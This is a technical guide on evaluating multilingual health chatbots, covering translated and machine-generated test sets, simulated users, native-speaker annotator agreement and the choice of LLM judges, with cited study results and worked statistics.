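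Implausible local detail is harder to define, but native speakers notice it at once. When Putri and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo adapt English questions to Indonesia, it sensibly replaced snow with volcanic ash, but it also turned an orchestra pit into an "orchestra well" and overused the Komodo dragon. In a trial run with Sundanese, the bald eagle became a nonexistent creature whose name means "eagle flower". A similar error in a health test would be a medicine that no local pharmacy sells.

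### Faults in translated prompts

Translated test sets have problems that a grammar check alone would miss. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how an international network of government AI safety institutes tested the safety of two models in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the results.

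The machine translations into Cantonese needed extensive correction. The translation system kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin and inserted simplified characters, although the intended readers, Hong Kong speakers, use traditional ones. The Farsi translations were in formal Farsi, which differs substantially from the informal language people may use with a chatbot.

Some translated prompts also kept their English names, which made them mixed-language text and a weaker test. One Telugu prompt asked whether a man living in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika. The model's answer was incomprehensible and switched between Telugu and English. That answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed because of its Telugu or because of the Japanese names.

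One prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test how a model handles a request to misuse a copyrighted work. But the Cantonese evaluation took the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on Eliot's work expired on 1 January 2016. The request was therefore harmless, and a model would have been wrong to refuse it. A health team faces the same problem with vaccination schedules, emergency numbers and prescription rules. These all differ between Brazil, Portugal and Mozambique, so specifying only "Portuguese" is not enough to determine which ones apply.

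If the chatbot can use tools, such as a search of clinic appointments, translation can also stop those tools from working. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later test by the same network, with about 1,200 translated tasks and 1,000 translated tools. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, which made the tool fail. A team that sees only the final score would blame the chatbot for such failures. The institutes reviewed the translations by hand but couldn't test every function, and they concluded that uneven translation had added noise to the safety results.

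### An audit procedure

The following procedure would suit the health team.

1. Write down who the users are. Include their region, dialect and script, how they type on a phone, and which country's laws and health system apply.
2. Draw 50 whole conversations at random, spread over all topics, user types and prompts. Mix in ten that native speakers wrote, without marking them.
3. Have two native speakers read every conversation from start to finish, separately. For each fault they note the type and whether it is cosmetic (a typo), unnatural (nobody would write this) or breaking (it changes the meaning or the right answer).
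4. Count the conversations with at least one breaking fault, and look at which topics and prompts they come from.
5. If most of them come from one prompt or topic, rewrite that prompt, regenerate that part and audit a fresh sample of it. If they are everywhere, change the generator or pay for a correction of the whole set.
6. Run the chatbot on both the original and the corrected versions of the sample, to see whether the faults affect its score.

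Checking 50 conversations gives only a rough estimate of how many have a breaking fault. If eight do, the true share is probably between 8% and 29%. If none do, the share could still be as high as 6%, or 60 conversations in the full set. But a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 5% of conversations, which is usually enough to spot a bad prompt.

The planted human conversations in step 2 give the team a baseline, since readers find fault with human writing too. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) asked 16 language-technology researchers to compare machine-written questions with human-written ones from established English reading tests. For one of the tests, the researchers judged 65% of the machine-written questions valid, but only 58% of the human-written ones.

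### Comparing the set with human-written conversations

To find out whether the generated set measures the right thing, the team needs something to compare it with. Real messages from patients are best, if privacy rules allow their use. Otherwise native speakers can write 100 or 200 messages on the same list of topics. The team can then make three comparisons:

- **Difficulty:** does the same chatbot score about the same on both sets?
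- **Rankings:** do several chatbots come out in the same order on both?
- **Coverage:** which topics and kinds of behaviour appear in one set and not in the other?

Published results mostly suggest that generated test questions are easier than human-written ones. Putri and colleagues had native speakers write about 1,500 questions in each language, using the same categories and concepts they gave GPT-4 Turbo. The tested models generally scored higher on the generated questions, although the gap was smaller for the stronger GPT models. Correcting the errors in the generated questions had little effect on the scores. So a team could correct every error its native speakers find and still have a test that is too easy.

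Gill and colleagues report the clearest numbers. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two English reading tests, CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities. They kept a question only if one of the researchers judged it valid and at least two of three people agreed on its answer. They then tested five models on the human-written and generated versions. The scores below are out of 100 and measure accuracy for CondaQA and word overlap with the right answer for DROP.

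| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

The generated DROP questions were much easier for every model, with scores 17 to 24 points higher. The differences on CondaQA were smaller, and Llama's score barely rose. On a stricter measure that required correct answers for all four versions of a passage, Llama's score fell from 51.2 to 36.4.

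The human reviewers had not warned of this. They often preferred the generated material because it followed the guidelines more closely, and Gill and colleagues suspect its simplicity was the reason. Reviewers who check only whether each item is correct and natural may well favour easy items.

In the same table, the five models rank in the same order on both versions of DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last place on the human-written version to first on the generated one, and the rank correlation between the two versions is −0.3. Some of this may be chance, since the human-written version separated the models by only 11 points. But a team that chose among these models using the generated version would have picked the one that did worst on the original.

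Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, studied rankings more broadly. Six models wrote synthetic versions of six existing datasets, then took both the real and the synthetic tests. On the task of recognising what users want from their requests about flights, the test written by GPT-4o ranked the models almost correctly. The rank correlation was 0.94, which with six models means that only two adjacent models swapped places. But the scores had a typical error of about 33 points out of 100 (the square root of the mean squared error, which was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). On the hardest task, finding names of people, parties and places in political text, the ranking could also be wrong, with a correlation of only 0.09 in the worst case.

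This suggests that a generated set is safer for choosing between two versions of a chatbot than for claiming that one of them is "92% acceptable". Whether it can reliably identify the better version still depends on the task, and judging medical advice is much harder than recognising a flight request. Checking whether the generated set ranks chatbots in the same order as another test also requires more than a few chatbots. Three chatbots can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated tests would agree completely one time in six. The team can make the check more informative by including a few general-purpose models alongside its own chatbot versions.

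The difficulty check needs a reasonable number of human-written messages as well. If the chatbot scores 92% on 1,000 generated conversations and 80% on 100 human-written ones, with the same people grading both, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points. The team could be fairly sure that the generated set is easier, but a 5-point gap could be due to chance.

Counting topics is only a partial check of coverage, because two sets can share a topic and treat it very differently. Given the concept of crackers, GPT-4 Turbo asked for their main ingredient, while a human writer asked about *kerupuk rambak*, a particular kind of Indonesian cracker. Putri and colleagues counted 8,596 different words in the human-written questions and 6,677 in the generated ones, but the human-written set was about a third larger, which must explain part of the difference.

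The comparison should look for behaviour that real users rarely show and for behaviour that simulated users leave out. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) separates the two when comparing simulated users with 10,000 real conversations about coding and writing. For the health team, the first might be a patient who thanks the chatbot in every message, and the second a patient who asks about a neighbour's pills in the middle of a question about a rash. A native speaker can list such behaviours while reading both sets. The omissions matter more because a chatbot may fail on behaviour that the test doesn't include.

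### When the generator and the chatbot run on the same model

A chatbot may also have an unfair advantage on a test written by its own underlying model, because it shares that model's gaps. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of this advantage by itself, because some generators write tests that are easier for every chatbot.

Maheshwari and colleagues separate the two effects with a measure they call the bias factor. Let $m_K^J$ be the score of model $K$ on the test written by model $J$, and $\bar{m}^J$ the average score of all $n$ models on that test. The lead of $K$ on that test is

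$$a_K^J = m_K^J - \bar{m}^J$$

and the bias factor is its lead on its own test minus its average lead on the others:

$$b_K = a_K^K - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{J \neq K} a_K^J$$

For example, suppose a model scores 10 points above average on its own test (90 versus 80) and 4 points above average on other models' tests. Its bias factor is the difference, 6 points, or 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The largest average in the study was indeed 0.06, for the small model Mixtral 8x7B, which reached 0.22 on one of the six datasets. GPT-4o averaged 0.03 and the larger Mixtral 0.02. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more biased towards their own data, but only the Mixtral models clearly fit this. GPT-4o was more biased than GPT-4o-mini, and both Llama models did slightly worse on their own tests than on others. (The average printed for Llama 3 70B, −0.095, is really the sum of its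 six values. The average is −0.016.)

In these tasks, the bias was usually a few points and occasionally large. All the datasets were in English. For low-resource languages, the nearest evidence is the translation experiment by Xu and colleagues, where the bias was larger when the model also judged the results. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) also reports bias in search engine tests in which LLMs had written the queries, the labels or both, and warns that its effect can be significant.

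The usual remedy is to use a generator from a different model family. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends this for audits of software that ranks job applicants. If the same family writes and ranks the test résumés, an apparent bias against some applicants may only mean that the model ranks its own style higher. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest averaging over tests from several generators, which also evens out differences in difficulty. In a language that only one model can write, neither option is available, so the human-written messages are the only fair way to compare a chatbot built on that model with competing chatbots.

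### Simulated users

The test conversations described so far were fixed texts. A team can also have a model play the patient and respond to what the chatbot writes, which makes longer conversations possible. The simulated patient then has to behave like a real one throughout the conversation.

According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated users create an "easy mode" for AI agents. In customer-service tasks, an agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users, and it did better with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators than with people. Simulated customers tend to give a full name, email address, order number and date in the first message, whereas a real customer may just ask for help with "a return under Sarah". Real customers also lose patience, while simulated ones put up with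 the agent's mistakes. Some simulators even introduced themselves as the customer-service agent.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each participant chatted with a shopping assistant running on GPT-4o to complete 4 of 18 tasks, such as returning an order. The researchers had sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by running each five times with a simulated user. They then computed a calibration error:

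$$\text{error} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the assistant's success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. An error of 0 would mean that simulated users predict the results with real users perfectly. These are the figures for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error | Success rate |
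|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulation was most accurate for speakers of Standard American English. The assistant's success rate did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but it did between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and this gap grew with age. Among participants over 55, the assistant succeeded 52% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 33% of the time with AAVE speakers, although only 22 people in this age group spoke AAVE.

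The simulated users were easier for the assistant than real people on some tasks and harder on others. The assistant succeeded with only 39% of the American participants on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs, but with 31% on tasks where it had failed every simulated run. Part of the second gap is probably chance, because an assistant that fails a task five times in a row will sometimes succeed on the sixth try. The same assistant's success rate on the full set of tasks also varied with the simulator, from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

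These studies were all done in English, with an assistant that is now old. Simulated users were less accurate for a dialect of American English, so they are probably no better for Bemba, but none of the studies tested that. The health team could tell its simulated patient to write short messages and to reveal facts only when the chatbot asks. It should also run the test with at least two models as the patient, and compare the results with a few dozen conversations by real speakers.

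### The case for generated test sets

Despite these problems, a generated set can cover rare events. A hundred messages by native speakers may not include a single snakebite or overdose, but a generator can produce 20 of each. It can also write the same message as if from a mother and from a father, so the team can check whether the chatbot treats them differently.

Generated sets are also cheaper, but the cost of checking them reduces the saving. Putri and colleagues spent more than $3,000 on their human-written questions, or about a dollar each. Generating the questions cost far less. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers, or about $1.40 each, to check that their generated questions had clear solutions. The comparison is loose because pay and tasks differed between the projects, but a team that checks every generated item properly may spend as much as it would have on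 human writing. The saving comes mainly from auditing a sample instead of every item, which is reasonable only if the sample comes out well.

Privacy is a stronger argument in health care, where the law may forbid using patients' messages in a test. Maheshwari and colleagues name health care and banking as fields where synthetic data can replace real data that can't be used. But their method puts a few real examples in the generator's prompt, so the health team would have to use invented examples to avoid sending patients' messages to the company that runs the model.

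For most teams, the sensible choice is a large generated set and a small human-written one, scored separately. Putri and colleagues give the same advice to users of their generated questions, because a high score on those alone doesn't show that a model is robust. If the health chatbot gets 92% on the generated conversations and 80% on the human-written ones, its managers should see both scores, and the 80% is the better guess at how it will do with patients.

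## Native-speaker annotators and how far they agree

To test its judge, the health team needs people who read the target language to label some of the chatbot's responses. Those labels serve as the correct answers, so when an annotator is wrong and the judge is right, the judge is marked wrong. Careless or badly chosen annotators can therefore make a good judge look poor.

### Choosing annotators

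For many low-resource languages, being a native speaker isn't enough to qualify someone as an annotator. About 1.5 million people speak Rohingya, mostly in Myanmar but also in refugee communities in Bangladesh and Thailand. According to *Rohingya (Hanifi Rohingya) Orthography Notes* (Ishida, 2024), they write it in four scripts: Hanifi Rohingya, Arabic, Latin and Myanmar. An annotator who reads only the Latin script can't grade a response written in the Hanifi Rohingya script.

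Annotators also need to understand roughly what the users understand. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language barriers in aid, points to differences between women's and men's understanding of second languages, and to the importance of spoken Rohingya, in its *Learning review of language inclusion in the Rohingya response* (2023). A panel of educated young men might therefore approve a response full of borrowed words that many women in the camps would not follow. Some languages can't be tested in writing unless someone invents a convention for writing them. Reitmaier, Raju and colleagues (2024), in *Cultivating Spoken Language Technologies for Unwritten Languages*, worked with a farming community in western India whose language, Gormati, has no native script, so annotators there would have to listen to the responses.

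Spelling can vary a lot even within a single script. In Langa, a township of Cape Town, isiXhosa speakers mix in words from other languages and often spell the same word differently. An annotator who learned the standard spelling at school may mark the borrowed words and variant spellings as wrong. The team should decide in advance which spellings are acceptable and keep the text as the chatbot wrote it. If it also needs a standardised version, for example to count words, it can store both. The web page for CLEAR Global's *Shuwa Arabic voice dataset* lists a collection of sentences in Marma, a language of Bangladesh, that includes both versions.

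Published studies differ in how well their annotators match the public. *Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages* (Umutlu, Cengiz et al., 2025) used 31 annotators to check 17 Turkish datasets, 24 of them undergraduates and 24 of them men. Such a group is probably fine for judging grammar, but less suited to judging whether a grandmother would understand a text. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma et al., 2024) had people grade responses from 30 models in ten Indian languages. The annotators were hired through Karya, a data company that recruits in every Indian state, mainly in rural and marginalised communities. But the study recorded only that the annotators were native speakers, so nobody can check whether disagreements were related to region or dialect. The health team should ask each annotator for region, dialect, scripts, age group and other languages, and store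 the answers with the labels.

### Language skill and medical knowledge

The best annotator for the health team is a nurse who speaks the language and comes from the region. If there are too few such nurses, the team can split the work. Native speakers judge whether the response is understandable and natural, and write down in English what it tells the user to do. A clinician then judges whether that advice is safe.

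This is better than giving the clinician a machine translation, which can hide the error the team is looking for. In the earlier example of the word for hot weather, a translation system with the same gap as the chatbot would translate the word as "fever", and the clinician would see nothing wrong. A native speaker would note that the response is about the weather.

Asking native speakers to check facts without expert help is a bad idea. In the study by Watts and colleagues, annotators found the question about hallucinations (content the model made up) harder than the others and had to spend time searching online to answer it. Experts don't settle every question, because they also disagree with each other, as the labels for the healthcare judge described earlier show.

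### Guidelines and pilot rounds

Annotators need written guidelines with a definition and examples for every label. For the Turkish datasets, specialists in language and sociology wrote the guidelines, and every annotator studied them before starting. The guidelines covered details that a general instruction to check for "cultural fit" would leave out, such as the use of inches and gallons in a text for Turkish readers.

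Guidelines can also cause disagreement. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), 18 bilingual annotators labelled chatbot responses in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. They were supposed to choose "ambiguous" if they were unsure, but "unsafe" if they were in doubt and a response felt 60/40 unsafe. Two careful annotators with the same doubt could each follow a rule and give different labels. The definitions also overlap, since "safe" includes a clear and appropriate refusal, while "refusal" covers any clear refusal that adds nothing harmful.

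Another tip allowed annotators to use Google Translate if needed. This may help with an unfamiliar word, but an annotator who needs it for whole responses cannot independently judge how well a model handles the language.

A pilot round reveals such problems with little work. Annotators separately label the same 30 or so responses, then compare labels and discuss the differences. The team rewrites the rules that caused disagreement and tries again with new responses, because people remember what they agreed about the old ones. Watts and colleagues changed both their guidelines and their training after a pilot, and they screened annotators before the main round.

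For the health team, it would work better to ask annotators separately whether a response is in the right language, whether the user would understand it, and whether its advice is safe. With a single "acceptable" label, one annotator will reject a response for clumsy grammar while another accepts it for sound advice, and the label won't show why. The team can still use a fixed rule to combine the separate answers into pass or fail.

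### Labels per item, adjudication and blinding

Studies often collect three labels per item, because three annotators choosing between two options always produce a majority. With more options, all three can disagree. Watts and colleagues counted such cases as a tie in pairwise comparison and took the average score in direct assessment. However, at the five minutes per item their annotators needed, labelling 1,000 responses three times would take 250 hours.

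The alternative to a majority vote is adjudication, in which an experienced reviewer decides the disputed items. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used a senior reviewer for this. Adjudication makes sense in health, where two annotators can easily overlook a dangerous dose that a third noticed. The team should also keep the original labels and compute agreement from those, because labels agree almost by definition once people have discussed them.

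Neither the annotators nor the adjudicator should see the judge's verdict. Suppose an annotator working alone would disagree with the judge on 20% of responses, but switches to the judge's label in half of those cases after seeing it. Measured agreement would rise from 80% to 90% even though the judge hadn't improved. Asking annotators "is the judge right?" risks the same bias. The chatbots' names should also be hidden, as they were in the study by Watts and colleagues, because annotators may expect more of a famous model.

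### Published agreement between people

The table below shows how far people agreed with each other in several studies. In one of them, *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three reviewers per language scored the translations of 100 questions.

| Study | Languages | Task | Labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues | 10 Indian languages | Better of two responses, or a tie | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.54, raw 70% |
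| Watts and colleagues | The same 10 | Scores for language, task quality and hallucination | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.49, raw 70% |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 12 South Asian languages | Safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous | Several, for a subset | 0.67 |
| Umutlu and colleagues | Turkish | Pass or fail on six criteria | 3 | Robust Fleiss' kappa of 0.2 or more in 99 of 102 cases |
| *The Alignment Veto* | Arabic, Persian, Turkish | Translation quality from 1 to 5 | 3 | Fleiss' kappa 0.47 to 0.67, lowest in Turkish |

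Native speakers given guidelines often reach a kappa of only about 0.5 with each other. A team that requires a kappa of 0.8 from its LLM judge may therefore be requiring more agreement than its own annotators can reach.

The figures from Watts and colleagues are the most useful because they cover chatbot responses, with three labels on every item. Raw agreement was 70% in both pairwise comparison and direct assessment, but kappa was lower in direct assessment because chance agreement was higher, at about 41% compared with 35%, working backwards from the two averages. One likely reason for the higher chance agreement is that the hallucination question had only two possible answers. In direct assessment, agreement between people was similar in all ten languages, so if a judge does worse in Bengali than in Hindi, worse human labels are probably not the explanation.

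The 0.67 from Pattnayak and Chowdhuri is harder to use because they don't give the size of the subset that more than one person labelled, or a value for each language. With 18 annotators for 12 languages, some languages may have had only one or two. The figure also happens to equal their weighted kappa between judge and humans, which is a different quantity.

The Turkish result sounds better than it is. Umutlu and colleagues wanted to avoid the kappa paradox, so they used a "robust" version of Fleiss' kappa. It repeatedly shuffles the label counts within each item, which makes both labels about equally common, and then recalculates kappa. With two labels, the result is close to

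$$\kappa_r \approx 2P - 1$$

where $P$ is the average share of annotator pairs that agree on an item. A value of 0.2 therefore means that pairs agreed 60% of the time, when tossing coins would give 50%. That is a low bar to clear in 99 of 102 cases. Robust values also can't be compared with ordinary ones. The lopsided set of 100 responses from the introduction to kappa would have a robust kappa of about 0.80 instead of −0.05.

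*The Alignment Veto* describes its reviewers' agreement as high because their average scores were close. The three Turkish reviewers averaged 4.52, 4.56 and 4.53, but their kappa was 0.47. Similar averages don't show that reviewers agree on individual items, which is what matters for a validation sample. If one reviewer gives a 5 to every odd-numbered translation and a 4 to every even-numbered one, and another does the reverse, both average 4.5 but they never agree.

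It is also worth checking whether a reported agreement rate compares people with each other or with an LLM. In *UPDESH* (2025), a project on training data for 13 Indian languages, the paragraph on "inter-annotator agreement" reports how often an LLM judge agreed with human evaluators. That rate doesn't measure how reliable the human labels were.

All the languages in the table have much more digital text than Bemba or Aymara. Finding several qualified annotators is harder for smaller languages, and agreement may be lower where spelling and grammar are less standardised. The African-language ratings by DeRenzi and colleagues sometimes depended more on the linguist than on the model, which gives some reason to expect lower agreement.

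### Why annotators disagree

A low kappa indicates a problem but doesn't identify its cause. To find the cause, the team should calculate agreement for each pair of annotators and for each question, and count how often annotators confuse each pair of labels.

**Unclear guidelines** affect all annotators and cause disagreements mostly between two particular labels. In a second task in *The Alignment Veto*, three annotators sorted 100 questions into three tiers and disagreed mostly over whether a question belonged in the first or the second. With the safety guidelines described above, one would expect many responses that one annotator labels "safe" and another labels "refusal". The remedy is to rewrite the rule, add examples from the disputed items and relabel all the affected responses. If the guidelines were the problem, agreement should rise in the next round.

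**Dialect** splits annotators into regional groups. Members of a group agree with each other but disagree with the other group, mostly about grammar and naturalness and much less about whether the advice is safe. The team can see this only if it has recorded where annotators come from and has at least two from each region. Voting makes the problem worse, because two annotators from the capital will outvote one from the coast even if the chatbot's users live on the coast. The team should use annotators from the users' region or report results separately for each region. For harmless variants, such as the Dholuo spellings *sa* and *saa*, a line in the guidelines is enough.

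Careless work usually comes from one annotator, who disagrees with all the others, even on easy items. Suppose two annotators are each right 90% of the time on a pass/fail question and a third answers at random. The two good annotators agree with each other on 82% of items and with the third on 50%, for an average of 61%. Three mediocre annotators, each right 73% of the time, would have the same average, so distinguishing the two cases requires the agreement figure for each pair.

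Repeating items is another way to catch careless annotators. Watts and colleagues duplicated 10% of their pairwise comparisons with the two responses in reverse order, and annotators gave the same verdict over 90% of the time on average. They also had annotators record a spoken reason for each choice, because plausible reasons are hard to fake for hours. Very short working times and long runs of the same label are warning signs too. The team should replace a careless annotator's labels, but only after listening to the reasons, because an annotator who disagrees with everyone may be the only one who speaks the users' dialect or knows the medicine.

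**Real differences of opinion** persist despite better guidelines and careful work. Each annotator gives the same answer when the item comes up again, and each has a sensible reason. For example, one nurse thinks a chatbot may tell a mother to watch a mild fever overnight, while another thinks it should always send her to a clinic. Questions about culture may produce more of these differences, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the Indian study, annotators doing pairwise comparison reached a kappa of 0.50 on culturally specific prompts and 0.57 on the others. In direct assessment, the kappas were 0.47 and 0.49, and raw agreement was slightly higher on the cultural prompts.

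More training won't remove such differences, nor should it. The team can keep all the labels and report how annotators were divided, or remove the disputed items and report how many there were. If the chatbot needs a single standard, for example on when to send a child to a clinic, someone with medical responsibility should set it as a rule. Annotators then label whether the response follows the rule, even if they disagree with it.

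Annotators sometimes disagree because the options are too similar. Dasari and colleagues had annotators choose between two translations of each of 510 dialogues, and 304 of the choices favored the same method. But in more than 90% of the dialogues, one translation system had supplied most of the text under both methods. We can learn little about annotators from their disagreement over near-identical texts, and a tie option lets them report that the texts are too similar to choose between.

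Annotators can also agree with each other and still contradict the official answer, if that answer comes from English. *Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* describes a case of this in a translated dataset about whether one sentence implies another. *(*Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* (2020))*

The English sentence "Your speeches are inflammatory" implies "Your speeches upset people", but the Turkish versions mean roughly "Your speeches are provocative" and "Your speeches make people sad". The annotators gave both translations top marks but said the first no longer implied the second. If the health team translates English test items that already have labels, native speakers should relabel the translations.

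### The limit that human error sets

Even good annotators make mistakes, and these limit how well any judge can appear to do. Take a pass/fail question that two annotators each answer correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

If two annotators each label 90% of items correctly on a two-label task, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items. A perfect judge would agree with either annotator on 90% of items. The other 10% would look like judge errors, but they would all be the annotator's mistakes.

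The calculation doesn't work as well in reverse, from agreement to accuracy. Agreement of 82% could also come from one perfect annotator and one who is right 82% of the time. If the annotators' errors aren't independent, agreement can be much higher than their accuracy would predict. For example, two annotators who misunderstand a medical term in the same way will agree on the wrong answer.

Kappa also has an upper limit, which falls as the chatbot improves. The values below assume that annotators judge both good and bad responses correctly 90% of the time.

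| Responses that are truly acceptable | Kappa between two annotators | Perfect judge against one annotator | Perfect judge against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.76 |

A majority of three such annotators is right 97.2% of the time, which is why the last column is much higher. This figure also holds only if their errors are independent, since voting can't correct a misunderstanding that all three share.

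Annotator errors distort a judge's measured specificity most. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses are acceptable and 50 are not. An annotator with 90% accuracy correctly rejects 45 of the bad responses and wrongly rejects 95 of the good ones. A perfect judge rejects only 45 of those 140 responses, so its measured specificity is 32%. The team would conclude that the judge misses most bad responses, even though it catches all of them.

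One way to reduce this problem is to have two more people label only the 140 responses that the first annotator rejected, and let the majority decide. On average, this leaves about 18 wrongly rejected responses and nearly all of the 45 correct rejections, which raises the perfect judge's measured specificity to 71%. It takes 1,280 labels instead of the 3,000 needed to label everything three times. However, the five bad responses that the first annotator accepted remain labelled acceptable, so a team worried about rare dangerous advice should also recheck a random sample of the accepted responses. Rechecking only the responses on which human and judge disagree would bias the labels towards the judge, because every correction would change a label to match the judge's.

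Human error also complicates the claim that a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Suppose the judge and the annotators are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. The judge will match the majority of three annotators on 88% of items, while any two annotators will match on only 82%. The judge looks better than the annotators, although it is equally accurate, because the majority label is more accurate than a single person's. Watts and colleagues compare their judge with the combined human label, so the small gap they report between judge and humans in pairwise comparison probably understates the real difference. A fairer test would leave out each annotator in turn and compare how well that annotator and the judge agree with the remaining annotators.

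## Choosing and setting up the judge

The health team now has to choose a model to grade the chatbot's responses and write a prompt for it. The prompt normally contains the user's message, the chatbot's response and a rubric, which explains what each score or label means. It can also contain a reference answer, a good answer that someone wrote in advance.

The choice of judge model affects scores more than the choice of prompt. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four open models as judges with nine kinds of prompt, on texts in 27 mostly African languages. Differences between the judges explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, while differences between the prompts explained only 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from how judges and prompts combined, because a prompt that raised one judge's scores could lower another's. It therefore makes sense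 to choose the model first and then test prompts on it, instead of copying a prompt that worked for a different model.

### A general model or a fine-tuned judge

A general model can judge without preparation. A fine-tuned judge is usually a smaller model with extra training on graded answers. It can run on the team's own computers, which keeps patients' messages private, and it stays the same until the team changes it.

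Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, trained judges called Hercule for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. They fine-tuned each one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 100,000 graded answers that GPT-4o had translated into the judge's language. To test the judges, they had GPT-4o answer 500 prompts, aiming each answer at a particular score from 1 to 5, and checked that the answers fitted those scores. Hercule's agreement with the scores, measured by average weighted kappa, was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for a Llama model about 50 times Hercule's size.

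But this kappa measures agreement with GPT-4o's target scores, not with native speakers. In a separate test, three native speakers scored each of 100 responses by ordinary models in four of the languages. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the judges' scores and the average human score, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

| Judge | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
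|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hercule 8B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Hercule is still ahead on average, at 0.62 against 0.57 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o does better in Hindi. The differences in Bengali mean little because, with 100 responses, a measured correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true value from 0.24 to 0.57.

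Hercule's lead on the first test is probably due partly to its training data, which was made the same way as the test answers, by having a GPT model write an answer to fit a given score. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) compared judges when training and test data match and when they don't. They trained judges in English, Spanish and Basque and tested them on translations of two datasets, the set of 500 prompts from Doddapaneni and colleagues, which matches the training data, and FLASK, a set of 2,000 answers with human scores.

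On the matching data, a fine-tuned 8B model was level with GPT-5.2 in English and Spanish and ahead of it in Basque, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.70. On FLASK in Basque, GPT-5.2 reached 0.61 without extra training. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model from 0.21 to 0.31 but lowered a 70B model from 0.42 to 0.34. Another table in the paper puts the untrained 70B model at 0.37, which would make the drop small. In English, the drop is clear on either figure. With more training, the 70B model gave the top score to more and more answers. It became slightly better at grading readability and conciseness but worse at grading factuality, logic and harmlessness, which matter most in health advice.

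For FLASK, people scored the English answers, and a Basque version of Llama then translated them. The Basque results reuse those scores, which is valid only if translation made no answer better or worse.

If a team trains a judge, it should start from a model that already knows the language. In Basque, a Basque-proficient model with English training data beat a general Llama model with Basque training data (0.76 against 0.72). But a model built for the language isn't always the better base. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that Sarvam, a small model trained for Indian languages, made a worse judge than a Gemma model of similar size. They also found training data in a related language can help. A judge trained only on English had a kappa of 0.08 in Hindi, while one trained on Bengali reached 0.74.

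Ready-made multilingual judges are another option. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judges on 72 languages, and these judges beat a model up to nine times their size on multilingual benchmarks. But a judge described as multilingual can still perform poorly in the target language. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* used three small judges, including the multilingual M-Prometheus, to score the quality of Bashkir text. The correlation with native speakers' scores was only 0.16, which could easily be due to chance. Fu and Liu found that neither multilingual training nor a larger model made judges more consistent across languages.

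A sensible default for the health team is the general model that is most proficient in the language. Fine-tuning is worth considering if the team already has thousands of graded health responses. The team should then compare the fine-tuned judge with the untuned one on human labels that weren't used to train either.

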